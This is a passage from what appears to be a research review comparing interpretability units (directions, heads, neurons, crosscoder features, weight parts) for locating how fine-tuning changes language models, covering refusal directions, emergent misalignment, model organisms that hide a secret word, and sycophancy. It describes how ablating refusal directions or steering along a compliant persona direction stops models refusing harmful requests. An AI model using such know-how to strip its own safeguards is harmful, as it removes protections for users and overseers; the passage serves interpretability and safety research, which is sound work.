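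A further experiment gives better evidence that there are several refusal directions. The team trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector and found that ablating either one still weakened the other in later layers. This can happen because the layers between them are nonlinear. The team then penalized this interaction during training, so that ablating one direction would leave the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several refusal directions, each less effective than the one before but all more effective than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

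The penalty covered only the last token of the prompt, so the directions may still interact elsewhere. The team also trained all of them towards the same target answers, which it had produced by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction.

Each of these experiments took place within a single chat model, so they don't show how many of the dimensions chat training changed. To test whether the extra dimensions carry any of the difference between a chat model and its base model, one could copy the chat model's projections on all the edges into the base model, then copy only its projection on the middle, and compare the effects.

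### Eleven directions with one main effect

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a separate difference-in-means vector for each of 11 sets of prompts. The sets give a model different reasons to decline, such as hate speech, missing information, a request for professional advice, or a question that treats the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these vectors were typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

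Adding any of the 11 vectors had almost the same effect. At the chosen strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of the prompts it should have declined and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied with the vector. The vector from questions about the model as a person made Gemma stress that it isn't human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

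These results are compatible because vectors with moderate cosines can share a large component. If every pair among 11 unit vectors has a cosine of 0.5, each has a cosine of 0.74 with their average:

(1 + 10 × 0.5) / √(11 + 110 × 0.5) ≈ 0.74

Adding 10 units along any of them then adds 7.4 along the average. The similar refusal rates are also less informative than they look, because rates near 100% can't differ much.

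Ablation separated the directions more clearly. The table gives the share of refusals that disappeared, where the mixed direction comes from prompts drawn from all 11 sets:

| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 11, range | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| Mixed | 87% | 70% | 81% |

The shared component could also explain this pattern. Ablating one vector would remove about 0.74² ≈ 55% of a signal along the average, which may leave the model above its threshold for refusing. However, some of the paper's figures conflict. The text reports that ablating the general safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the table of ablation results shows that ablating it reversed only 2% of refusals in Gemma.

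A single direction from a broad enough set of prompts therefore captures much of whether these models refuse, but less of the reason they give and how they phrase the refusal.

### Misalignment directions specific to a domain

Different kinds of misaligned behavior may have less in common than different kinds of refusal do. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on advice that was appropriate in its context. One dataset contained advice to keep research data so that others could reproduce the results, and models trained on it also recommended keeping app users' private data. Training on a second dataset, about choosing animals by sex for breeding, led to answers that discriminated between men and women. Training on a third, which described dangerous feats such as animals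 leaping from cliffs, increased unsafe advice to people.

The share of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 1–3% to 29–51%, and the share about privacy rose from at most 2% to 12–31%. The share stayed at or below 2% on the general questions researchers use to detect emergent misalignment.

For each domain, the team subtracted the fine-tuned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this vector to the original model produced misaligned answers more often than adding a random vector did. The vectors from the three domains were nearly perpendicular, whereas earlier research on emergent misalignment had found cosines above 0.8 between vectors from different datasets.

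This doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because these models didn't show emergent misalignment. Their training answers were appropriate and their misbehavior stayed narrow. Discriminating by gender, keeping private data and recommending dangerous stunts have little in common beyond the label "misaligned", so a shared direction would have been surprising. The team also averaged the cosines over all layers, which could have hidden agreement in a few of them. The low cosines that Drake and Eberstadt found challenge the earlier finding more directly, because their datasets did cause broad misalignment.

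Bakman and colleagues also averaged the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models at the last token of the training questions, separately for each layer. Adding these averages to the original model's activations while it read the test questions made it misaligned more often than adding random vectors did. Training and test questions had similar activations before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted them in similar directions, as one would expect because a weight update has similar effects on similar inputs.

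To test whether the similarity mattered, the team subtracted the average activation on the test questions from the activations on the training questions during fine-tuning. This greatly reduced misalignment in most settings, although the model learned the training answers somewhat less well. Its loss on them fell from 3.99 to 1.32, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.94. The behavior in these models therefore seems to depend on a shift that appears on certain inputs, which a single average over unrelated text might miss.

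### A persona direction that suppresses refusal

Changing a model along one direction can also affect a behavior that researchers associate with a different direction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B's chat model reduced refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56% of the answers were incoherent or otherwise unusable. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69% to 32%.

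The persona direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Adding 10 units of it in Llama therefore directly removes only 1.8 units of refusal. Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts late in the network, where the model turns a refusal signal into text. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 didn't restore refusals in Llama, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 brought them back to 66%. Ablating the persona direction at layer 20 restored them to 96.8%, but ablating it at layer 18 had no effect.

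The last two results follow from the set-up. The experimenters added the vector at layer 20, so ablation there removes it, and ablation at layer 18 comes too early. The more informative ablation, at layer 22, restored refusals to 86%, which suggests that much of the effect still depended on the persona direction two layers later. Ablation at layer 24 restored them to 50%, so by then some of the effect had probably passed into other directions or into the earlier tokens that later layers read.

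Zhong and Li intervened within one model and didn't compare a model with its fine-tuned version. But if fine-tuning caused a similar shift along the persona direction, that shift could be mistaken for a change in how the model reads the refusal direction.

### One dictionary for two models

Difference-in-means requires two contrasting sets of inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests. The activation difference doesn't, but its average merges every change into one vector. Learned features offer a way to separate the changes without choosing a behavior in advance. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

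x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The constant vector b and the feature vectors d are the same for every input. The numbers z depend on the input, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero.

A crosscoder extends this to two models. It computes one set of numbers z from both models' activations on the same text, but gives each feature a separate vector for each model:

x(base) ≈ Σ z_i d_i(base)

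x(fine-tuned) ≈ Σ z_i d_i(fine-tuned)

Researchers then compare the lengths of a feature's two vectors. If the lengths are equal, both models use the feature. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the feature appears to be new.

Comparisons of base and chat models showed that this appearance can be false. Early crosscoders kept most features inactive with a penalty proportional to the length of what each feature writes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, cite earlier research showing that such a penalty can shrink vectors and decouple features. Shrinkage is easy to reproduce in a small calculation. Suppose a concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the crosscoder chooses a length s for each by minimising

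(true length − s)² + 0.2s

The best choice is the true length minus 0.1, which gives 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The concept therefore looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also had it. Decoupling, where the crosscoder uses separate features in the two models for a concept they share, also makes shared concepts look exclusive to one model. Kassem and colleagues avoid the penalty by keeping only the largest values of z across a batch of tokens and setting the rest to zero.

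Another option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the activation difference δ. Whatever the models have in common cancels before training, so the whole dictionary is available for describing changes. But unlike a crosscoder, this method doesn't distinguish features that are new in the fine-tuned model from old features that have become more active. The autoencoder can also store a constant offset in b, so the offset may not appear in the list of features. In narrowly fine-tuned models, such offsets can reveal the subject of the training data, so b is worth inspecting as well.

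### Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms

Narrow fine-tuning causes another problem for crosscoders, since they learn whatever most improves their reconstruction of both models' activations. Suppose a shared feature adds a vector of length 2 on one token in ten, and fine-tuning adds a vector of length 3 on one token in a hundred. Leaving out the shared feature adds 2² × 0.1 = 0.4 to the average squared error per token in each model, or 0.8 in total. Leaving out the new one adds 3² × 0.01 = 0.09. If the number of active features is limited, training will therefore favor the shared one.

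Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the training objective for predicting the activation difference:

δ ≈ Σ z_i (d_i(fine-tuned) − d_i(base))

The shared feature cancels in this difference, leaving the new one. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and exclude these when predicting δ. They also have each model write 100,000 answers to ordinary prompts and then run both models on all the answers, so that the text contains some effects of the fine-tuning.

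The ten test organisms came from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Six had learned bad medical, financial or sports advice, two had learned false facts, one concealed a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. For each organism, the team took the three features with the most unequal vectors and tested them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most. In all ten organisms, at least one of these features matched the known behavior. The next-best crosscoder, which also reserves some features for shared use, succeeded on six. Two simpler versions succeeded on about four, although for one of them the paper lists five successes but counts four.

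Two features stood out in the organisms trained on bad advice. Adding the first to the original chat model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the organism reduced misalignment, though the effect was smaller. The second controlled refusal, since adding it made both models refuse even harmless requests and subtracting it made them answer harmful ones. Training on bad advice had therefore changed the models in at least two ways, which a single average difference could have blended together.

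The method was weakest on the organism that preferred cats. Steering had little effect on general prompts, and adding the feature to the original model made it write about dogs and dolphins as well as cats. The team still counted this as a success, partly because the feature responded to number sequences and to words about cats.

The team also ran a blind test, in which a language model had to infer the subject of fine-tuning from the features' top examples and steered answers. Its scores were similar to the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens on bad advice and false facts, and lower on the preference for cats. The lens relies on an average activation difference, so the learned dictionary wasn't clearly better than an average at identifying what these organisms had learned, though it didn't need an agent to question the model.

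The team tested for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature's relative length was within 0.01 of the value for equal vectors. This was an easy test, because identical models have no activation differences to fit. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would better test how often the method picks out irrelevant changes.

### How many features change, and which ones matter

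Vetter and colleagues measured how widely misalignment is spread over learned features. They fine-tuned two versions of each of four chat models, one on good advice and one on bad advice from the same field. Comparing the two versions removes changes that come from the subject alone. On 44 prompts that tend to provoke misaligned answers, 7–27% of the features in existing dictionaries differed in average activation between the two versions. A small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change.

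In a dictionary of 131,000 features, 7–27% is about 9,000 to 35,000. That range probably reflects the prompts more than the fine-tuning. A feature's average activation is almost never exactly equal in two models unless the feature was inactive in both, so the 44 prompts probably never activated the remaining features. More varied prompts would raise the percentage even if the models stayed the same. The concentration of the change in a few features is more informative, although those features may not be the ones that cause misalignment.

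The size of a feature's change did not predict its effect, and a person reading feature descriptions identified causes of misalignment better than ranking by size of change did. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases were about things like prompt structure or particular tokens. The team read descriptions of the top features and picked about 30 candidates per model, such as ones for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to remove a model's restrictions. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when the team added them to the model trained on good advice. In the three models with a random comparison, the average best rate of coherent misaligned answers was 2–5% for the candidates and at most 0.2% for features drawn at random from the same top 200.

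Features can also describe what several directions have in common. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* ranks features by how much more often they are active on refused prompts than on answered ones. A few features ranked highly for all 11 sets of prompts, and a larger number ranked highly for only one or a few sets. A combination of each set's top features had an average cosine of 0.85–0.97 with that set's refusal direction. The 11 directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of partly the same features.

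By contrast, the 17-head experiment found no feature that could repair its medical model. That model came from Qwen2.5-7B, as did four of the organisms on which Delta-Crosscoder succeeded, including one trained on bad medical advice. But the tests differed. Kassem and colleagues tested whether a feature could shift behavior in the expected direction, while the 17-head experiment tested whether it could restore safe answers to medical questions. Vetter and colleagues similarly found that the features that best caused misalignment did not reliably remove it.

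### Copying weights instead of activations

Features and directions describe activations, which reflect everything earlier in the network. Sun and colleagues developed Weight Patching to look for the weights that store a difference between models. They run the base model with only one component's weights replaced by those of the fine-tuned model.

As in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, a component's output can change because its own weights changed or because its input from earlier components changed. Activation patching copies both effects, while Weight Patching produces only the first. A head with the same weights in both models can therefore score highly under activation patching but must score zero under Weight Patching.

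Sun and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models on instructions such as "answer in capital letters". They scored both activation patching and Weight Patching by movement towards their instruction-following direction. On the capital-letters task, activation patching gave higher scores to heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching gave higher scores to neurons in earlier layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

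They also traced backwards from the 20 highest-scoring heads to find neurons whose weight changes strengthened the input each head depended on. On average, Weight Patching had also picked 34–37% of these neurons. This supports the view that early neurons store much of the change and middle heads gather its effects and pass them on.

The method also distinguishes a neuron's input weights from its output vector. Ranking neurons by their input weights alone recovered much of the full ranking, while ranking them by their output vectors recovered far less. In these models, fine-tuning seems to have changed when neurons activate more than it changed what they output, as Yang and colleagues supposed for toxicity.

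Like other tests of single components, Weight Patching can miss changes that only work together, such as one neuron learning to write a signal and another learning to respond to it. Sun and colleagues observed a broadly similar collective effect when removing a modest set of early neurons caused a sudden collapse that no single neuron explained.

Their implementation also copies only the query and output weights of attention heads, because several heads may share key and value weights. It therefore misses changes stored in the key and value weights. Testing every neuron is slow, and took about 20 days of computation on three graphics cards for a 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient-based estimate took 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact method, compared with 80% in a 3-billion-parameter model.

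Weight Patching has been useful for studying a real difference between base and chat models, but only in how they follow six kinds of formatting instruction. The directions for the other tasks in the same benchmark were too weak to use. Sun and colleagues did not test refusal, toxicity or misaligned personas, and they say the method still needs to be validated on other behaviors.

### Splitting the weights into simpler parts

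Weight Patching still accepts heads and neurons as the units. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead learn the units from the weights. The work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and its collaborators. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each part takes the dot product of its input with one vector V and writes the result along one vector U. A matrix can be split into such parts in many ways, so the team trains the parts to be as dispensable as possible. A second network estimates which parts are needed for each token. Training then removes the others in many combinations, including ones an optimiser chooses to disrupt the output most, and penalises any change in the output.

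Testing combinations of parts reveals effects that cancel when the parts are removed together. If one part contributes 5 and another −5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result. The method therefore counts both as necessary, whereas a test that only removed them together would discard them.

The team applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were ever active, and 205 were needed for a typical token. Many parts of the attention matrices covered several heads. In one layer, a single pair of parts made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the pair reduced this attention across those heads. A ranking of heads would have split that one operation into several entries. But each part belongs to a single matrix, so parts have to be grouped to form a unit that spans layers. Braun and colleagues have a clustering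 method for this but rarely used it.

A small set of parts can be enough to produce a prediction without explaining it. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.59, and six parts alone raised this to 0.90. When an optimiser chose how strongly to restore the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005, while a larger set of 150 parts kept it at 0.44 under the same kind of test. The six parts could not suppress the other predictions that the rest of the network might make.

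The decomposition is imperfect. Scaling each part by its estimated importance raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.99, about the same as the original model's after 9% of its training. The model's output also changed drastically when the optimiser had 160 steps instead of 20 to find damaging combinations.

Braun and colleagues decomposed one small model and used the parts to edit its predictions of emoticons. They did not compare a base model with a fine-tuned one. A low-rank adapter might seem a natural place to start, because its update is already a sum of simple parts, ΔW = BA, with one part for each column of B and row of A. But that split isn't unique. For any invertible matrix R of the right size,

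BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

The update is the same on both sides, but it is split into different parts. To use the parts as units, a researcher would need a further rule for choosing among the splits, such as picking the one in which the fewest parts are necessary on each prompt.

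## Comparing units on equal terms

Researchers have located differences between models in heads, neurons, directions, learned features and pieces of weight, but mostly in separate experiments that measured success differently. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compare such units in a survey. They call each one a mediator, a term for an intermediate step through which a cause produces its effect. In a language model the cause is the input and the effect is the output, so any internal part that researchers can change separately may be a mediator. The usual measure of its importance is the indirect effect:

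indirect effect = output score with the part at its normal value − output score with the part at another value

If the other value comes from a second model running on the same text, this is cross-model patching. The survey mostly covers experiments on single models, but the strengths and weaknesses it lists apply to pairs of models too:

| Unit | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or sublayer | There are few enough to test them all | Each holds many kinds of information, so finding the right one explains little |
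| Neuron | It is small and easy to list | It often responds to several unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | It can capture joint effects | There are too many sets to search |
| Attention head | There are far fewer heads than neurons, and they move information between tokens | Its output has many dimensions and usually several functions |
| Direction | It often matches a concept that people can name | There are infinitely many, and finding one takes extra training or labeled data |
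| Subspace | It can hold a variable that no single neuron holds | The search usually needs a hypothesis in advance |

The survey uses "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, including those of the residual stream, and not only for MLP neurons.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the best unit depends on the researcher's goal. To explain a behavior without a prior hypothesis, they suggest starting with fine-grained learned units such as sparse autoencoder features. To test a specific hypothesis, they suggest subspaces. If the goal is only to locate something, a search over heads, neurons or layers may be enough. They warn, citing earlier research, that the places found by such a search aren't always the best ones to edit.

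### Five criteria

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) lists ten requirements for explaining how training changed a behavior and argues that no existing kind of method meets them all. Similarity measures can show where two models diverge, but not whether the divergence affects behavior. Crosscoders can find features that changed, but the change may not be specific to the training in question. Patching can test causes, but auditors may find the results hard to understand.

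Their list overlaps with the survey's measures for judging circuits, and together they suggest five criteria for a unit of localisation:

- Changing the unit in the fine-tuned model removes the behavioral difference, and changing it in the original model installs it.
- The change leaves other abilities alone.
- The same unit works on new prompts and after another training run.
- It works better than random units of the same size.
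- Its description is short.

The blog post *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* tested the 17 heads in Qwen2.5-7B only for removal. The toxic persona direction in GPT-4o passed tests of both removal and installation, so on this criterion the best result for a direction is more complete than the best result for heads.

Copying a head's output on the same prompt is also a fairly weak test, as Quirke (2026) shows in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, using Qwen2.5-7B and two other chat models. Removing five heads from Qwen lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on questions about clock times and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. By the usual standards, these results show that the head performs clock arithmetic.

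Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question. If the head carried the instruction to add, this should have moved the model towards the sum. The log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose more, by 1.338, in a control where both questions required the same computation, so the head had carried general information about the prompt. Quirke ran the full test on only about half of the planned combinations of model and task, and found no clean transfer in any of them. The method did detect a known kind of transfer in a control experiment, but it might miss other kinds.

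Patching the 17 heads may have worked for a similar reason. Each patch copied what the clean model's heads had computed about that particular medical question, which could include much of the answer. Copying the heads' outputs from a different question would test whether they carry a general signal for safe advice.

**Side effects.** Copying the heads and removing the direction at layer 15 both left accuracy on the elementary science test at 100%, but removing the direction at every layer lowered it to 89%. The tie at 100% is weak evidence that the first two methods have equal side effects, because a model can become much less confident before it starts getting answers wrong.

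A repair should also preserve anything useful that fine-tuning added. Otherwise, as the post acknowledges, one could go back to the original model. An organism trained only on bad advice gains no useful skill, so it can't show whether repairing heads or directions better preserves such skills. A suitable organism would learn both something useful and something harmful from the same training.

The components that a search finds can depend heavily on its settings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 45. The researchers disrupted the prompt by adding random noise or swapping in a different token, then looked for the attention heads that restored the answer. The two methods found mostly different heads. Cross-model patching avoids this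 choice because the other model supplies the replacement activations, but the experimenter must still choose the prompts and the score.

When the units are learned features, an apparent difference between two models can also come partly from the dictionary's settings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses crosscoders in which the features that seemed exclusive to one model differed from the shared ones in how often they were active. A toy model with known features reproduced this gap in frequency when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but the gap disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450 true features.

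*The Key Handoff* (2026) includes a strict random control in its study of how language models that combine attention with other kinds of layer look up information. The researchers chose eight attention heads using one set of examples and tested them on another. The eight heads carried 96% of the lookup effect and beat all 63 random sets of eight, which would happen by chance one time in 64.

The same test is easier for a direction to pass than for a set of heads. Random heads are working parts of the model, so replacing them can disrupt its computations. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so removing it does almost nothing. A harder control would be the average activation difference produced by a harmless fine-tune.

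Random controls also can't show that a location is specific to the behavior. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected the 200 neurons that best distinguished contrasting prompts in a small Llama chat model. The last three layers contained 87% of the neurons selected for refusal, 86.5% of those for naming capital cities, and 82.5% of those for making verbs agree with their subjects. The base models showed similar patterns. So although these refusal neurons are mostly in the last three layers, their location doesn't show what chat training changed.

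### How to measure the size of a unit

The fifth criterion, a short description, is harder to apply than it seems. The search in Qwen2.5-7B covered 1,008 heads and blocks of MLP neurons. The number of bits needed to specify which 17 of them to patch is

log₂(1,008 choose 17) ≈ 121

This is about as much information as 15 letters of plain text, so by this count the heads have a far shorter description than a direction in the same model. The direction has 3,584 numbers, which take 57,344 bits at 16 bits each. Keeping only the sign of each number still takes 3,584 bits, and if the numbers follow a bell curve, the result has a cosine of only about 0.80 with the original direction.

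But the patch needs more than the list of heads. For every token, it copies 2,176 new numbers from the clean model, which has to run alongside the bad one. Removing the direction needs no second model and uses the same 3,584 numbers for every token. After two tokens, the patch has copied 4,352 numbers, more than the direction contains.

A third way to count uses the fact that the patch requires both models. Anyone who has both can recompute the direction by averaging their activation difference over a set of medical prompts. If we treat the prompts and the averaging procedure as given, specifying the direction only requires naming one of 28 layers, which takes about 5 bits.

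| Measure | 17 heads | One direction, removed at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to name the unit | 121 | 57,344 |
| Bits to name it, given both models, the prompts and the procedure | 121 | about 5 |
| Numbers changed per token | 2,176 | 1 |
| Numbers supplied over 200 tokens | 435,200 | 3,584 |
| Second model needed at run time | Yes | No |
| Safe answers recovered, out of 27 lost | 24 | 7 |

The heads have the shorter description if we count only what it takes to name them, but the direction is smaller by the other measures of size. The direction also has much less effect, as the last row shows, which complicates the comparison. The post suggests that methods worked better the more parts they could combine. The 17 heads did best, followed by one direction and then one crosscoder feature, which left 31 of 36 answers unsafe. It is therefore hard to tell whether the heads did better because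 they are heads or because the patch could change so many numbers.

A fairer experiment would give both methods the same freedom. One option is to shift each of the 17 heads' outputs by a constant vector, the average difference between the two models. This would require 2,176 stored numbers and no second model. It could be compared with subtracting the average shift in the residual stream, which requires 3,584 numbers. Another option is to patch a 2,176-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, though this would replace 61% of the stream's dimensions at that layer.

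A long list of components can take more bits to specify than a direction. In Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues needed about 20,000 of roughly 352,000 neurons to reproduce most of the effect of safety training. Naming those neurons takes about 111,000 bits, compared with 65,536 for a 4,096-entry direction at 16 bits per number. The case for describing a difference by a direction gets stronger as the difference is spread more evenly across components.

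Some fine-tuned models also have a compact description of everything that training changed. The post describes its organisms as rank-1 adapters on the MLP output matrix, so each weight update is the product of two vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B these vectors have 18,944 and 3,584 entries, so the update takes 22,528 numbers per adapted layer. Adding these updates to the base model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, but they don't separate the harmful behavior from anything else that training changed.

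### What the benchmarks measure

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these units on the same tasks. One part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model represents a known variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers run the model on two questions and copy the coordinates that supposedly hold this variable from the first run into the second. If the correct option is third in the first question, the model should choose the third option in the second. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the output matches this prediction.

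This table gives the scores for answer position, averaged over layers:

| Unit copied | Gemma-2-2B, science questions | Llama-3.1-8B, science questions | Gemma-2-2B, simple questions | Llama-3.1-8B, simple questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 76 | 74 | 79 | 78 |
| Selected coordinates | 63 | 69 | 56 | 57 |
| Selected principal components | 64 | 72 | 55 | 65 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54 | 55 | 48 | 56 |
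| Whole residual stream | 43 | 47 | 43 | 49 |

The trained directions did best on most tasks. Mueller and colleagues note that this isn't surprising, because only the trained directions were learned from examples of the variable. The sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than the individual coordinates of the activation vector (called neurons in the paper). This weakens the survey's suggestion that autoencoder features are a strong starting point, at least when the variable is already known. No method did well at finding a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, and the models may not use one.

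Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the parts that Llama-3.1-8B uses to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They scored every part with a gradient-based estimate of its effect and kept the highest-scoring ones. To test whether these were enough, they replaced the activations of all the other parts with their averages. They also did the reverse, to test whether the behavior survived without the selected parts.

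About 200 neurons were almost enough to reproduce the behavior, and without them it almost disappeared. Getting the same results took about as many sparse autoencoder features, but about 100 times as many coordinates of the MLPs' outputs. The researchers suggest this is because neurons have a privileged basis and the output coordinates do not.

Autoencoder features were no better than ordinary coordinates in *MIB*, but Arora and colleagues needed far fewer features than output coordinates in their experiments. Both results can be true because the *MIB* score doesn't count how many coordinates or features a method copies, so a large set of coordinates can score as well as a small set of features. If a short description matters, the score has to include the size of the set.

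The other part of *MIB* does count size, and its results also depend on how size is counted. It measures a circuit's size by its connections, and a whole head or sublayer counts as all its outgoing connections. Circuits made of whole heads and sublayers did worse than circuits made of selected connections. When Llama-3.1-8B had to complete a sentence with the right name, the error was 0.17 for the best circuit of whole heads and sublayers, almost 0 for the best circuit of selected connections, and 0.74 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the number of connections that each whole head or sublayer adds.

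Each paper examines what one model does with different inputs, rather than comparing two versions of a model. Finding 200 neurons for verb agreement therefore doesn't show that a change in refusal or persona would involve so few. Verb agreement depends on a simple grammatical fact and is learned in pretraining, whereas the behaviors in fine-tuned models are often much broader.

*MIB*'s scoring method could also be used to compare two models. *MIB* measures how much of a behavior remains when only the selected parts keep their normal outputs and the rest are replaced, using the same kind of ratio as the share recovered in cross-model patching. If the normal outputs came from a fine-tuned model and the replacements from its original model, the ratio would be the share of the behavioral difference that the selected parts preserve. *MIB* calculates the ratio for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of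 the model to all of it, and plots the results as a curve. It summarizes the curve by the area under it, which treats higher ratios as better, and by the area between the curve and 1, which counts any departure from the full model's behavior as error.

For differences between models, the distance from 1 is a better measure than the area under the curve. When Yang, Sondej and colleagues patched four groups of neurons into GPT-2, the patch produced 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The extra 21 points would increase the area, although DPO did not produce them.

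### The case for each unit

The main argument for components is that the architecture computes with them, and they exist before anyone analyses the model. A fine-tuned model has the same list of heads and neurons as its parent, so a researcher can compare a head with its earlier version without fitting anything. Learned directions, by contrast, may need refitting after substantial fine-tuning.

There is some evidence that heads keep their functions as well as their places on the list. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies hints that lead chat models to change their answers to multiple-choice questions. In most of its models, it identifies three heads that attend to the hinted letter. The strongest of these already ranked first or second for attention to that letter in the corresponding base models, among all heads in a fixed range of layers, so post-training appears to have tuned an existing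 mechanism. But attention alone doesn't show that a head affects the answer, and the researchers did not patch individual heads in the base models. Even in the chat models, several of these heads had almost no effect on their own.

A component such as a head or neuron usually does several things. Restoring one to its original state can therefore undo changes unrelated to the behavior, and identifying it doesn't explain what it contributed.

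Directions have a different advantage because they describe what later layers can read. Those layers respond to the total signal, regardless of which components wrote it, so a list of those components can show a difference between models that has no effect on behavior.

Angles between directions, which a list of heads does not contain, may also help explain why narrow training has broad effects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a gradient-based account by Minegishi and colleagues, in which strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it.

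However, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that a sum of concept directions can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because adding the vectors for the three words gives the same result in any order. A model could use a separate direction for every combination of a word and a role, but 1,000 words and 10 roles would require 10,000 directions. The paper's alternative has one vector for each word, one for each role and a fixed rule for combining them, so 1,010 vectors would be enough. When the researchers replaced networks' internal representations with ones calculated by this kind of rule, the networks' behavior changed very little.

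This matters for behaviors that depend on who does what. A model that won't help a user threaten a neighbor, but will help a user whose neighbor is making threats, has to represent who is making the threats. A refusal direction could encode the result of that judgment without explaining how the model reached it.

Learned units might match what training changed more closely than either. Training adjusts weights to lower a loss and has no reason to respect the boundaries between heads, and some of the weight parts that Braun and colleagues found do span several heads. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, show that researchers can also choose how widely a behavior is spread. They write the fine-tuned weights as

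W = W(base) + M ⊙ ΔW

where ΔW is the weight change from fine-tuning, M is a grid of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. They then continue training both M and ΔW, making M as sparse as possible while keeping the loss on the fine-tuning task below a limit. This concentrated refusal, a fixed response and a Shakespearean style into sparse sets of weight changes.

Training M and ΔW together gave 2.4–2.9 times the sparsity of choosing M alone. The method therefore reorganised the behavior into fewer weights, rather than just uncovering a small set of changes that ordinary fine-tuning had already made. Lin and colleagues describe these weights as necessary by construction, since removing their changes restores the base model. That is equally true of the complete weight change in any fine-tuned model, so the size of the set is what matters. The gain in sparsity from joint training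 also means that two models can behave in much the same way even if the behavior is far more concentrated in one than in the other. A finding about where a difference lies therefore applies to a particular pair of models, not to refusal or any other behavior in general.

The remaining view is that the right unit depends on whether the aim is to monitor, repair or explain. Monitoring with a direction takes only one dot product per token and no second model. But the best place to read a signal may not be the best place to change it. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* reports experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which the experimenter induced with prompts. A probe detected it best at layer 21. When the experimenter stored one layer at a time at very low precision, compressing layer 19 lowered sycophancy by 42 points and a control task by 17. Compressing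 only the MLP in layer 18 had a similar effect.

The 17 heads outperformed the direction at repair, but so did putting three safe example answers in the prompt. Repair may therefore not require locating the difference. Explanation is more demanding because it must cover what changed, which components produce the change and how later layers use it. The mixed results suggest that the best unit depends on the task, and that success at monitoring or repair is only indirect evidence of where a difference lies.

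### Knowing what changed without knowing where

A common objection to directions is that they describe what changed but not where. Suppose a fine-tuned model's residual stream has shifted along a direction at layer 20, and steering along that direction makes the model give reckless advice. Any of the heads and neurons in the first 20 layers could have written the shift. An engineer can't tell from the direction alone which weights to restore, or whether one head or thousands of neurons are responsible.

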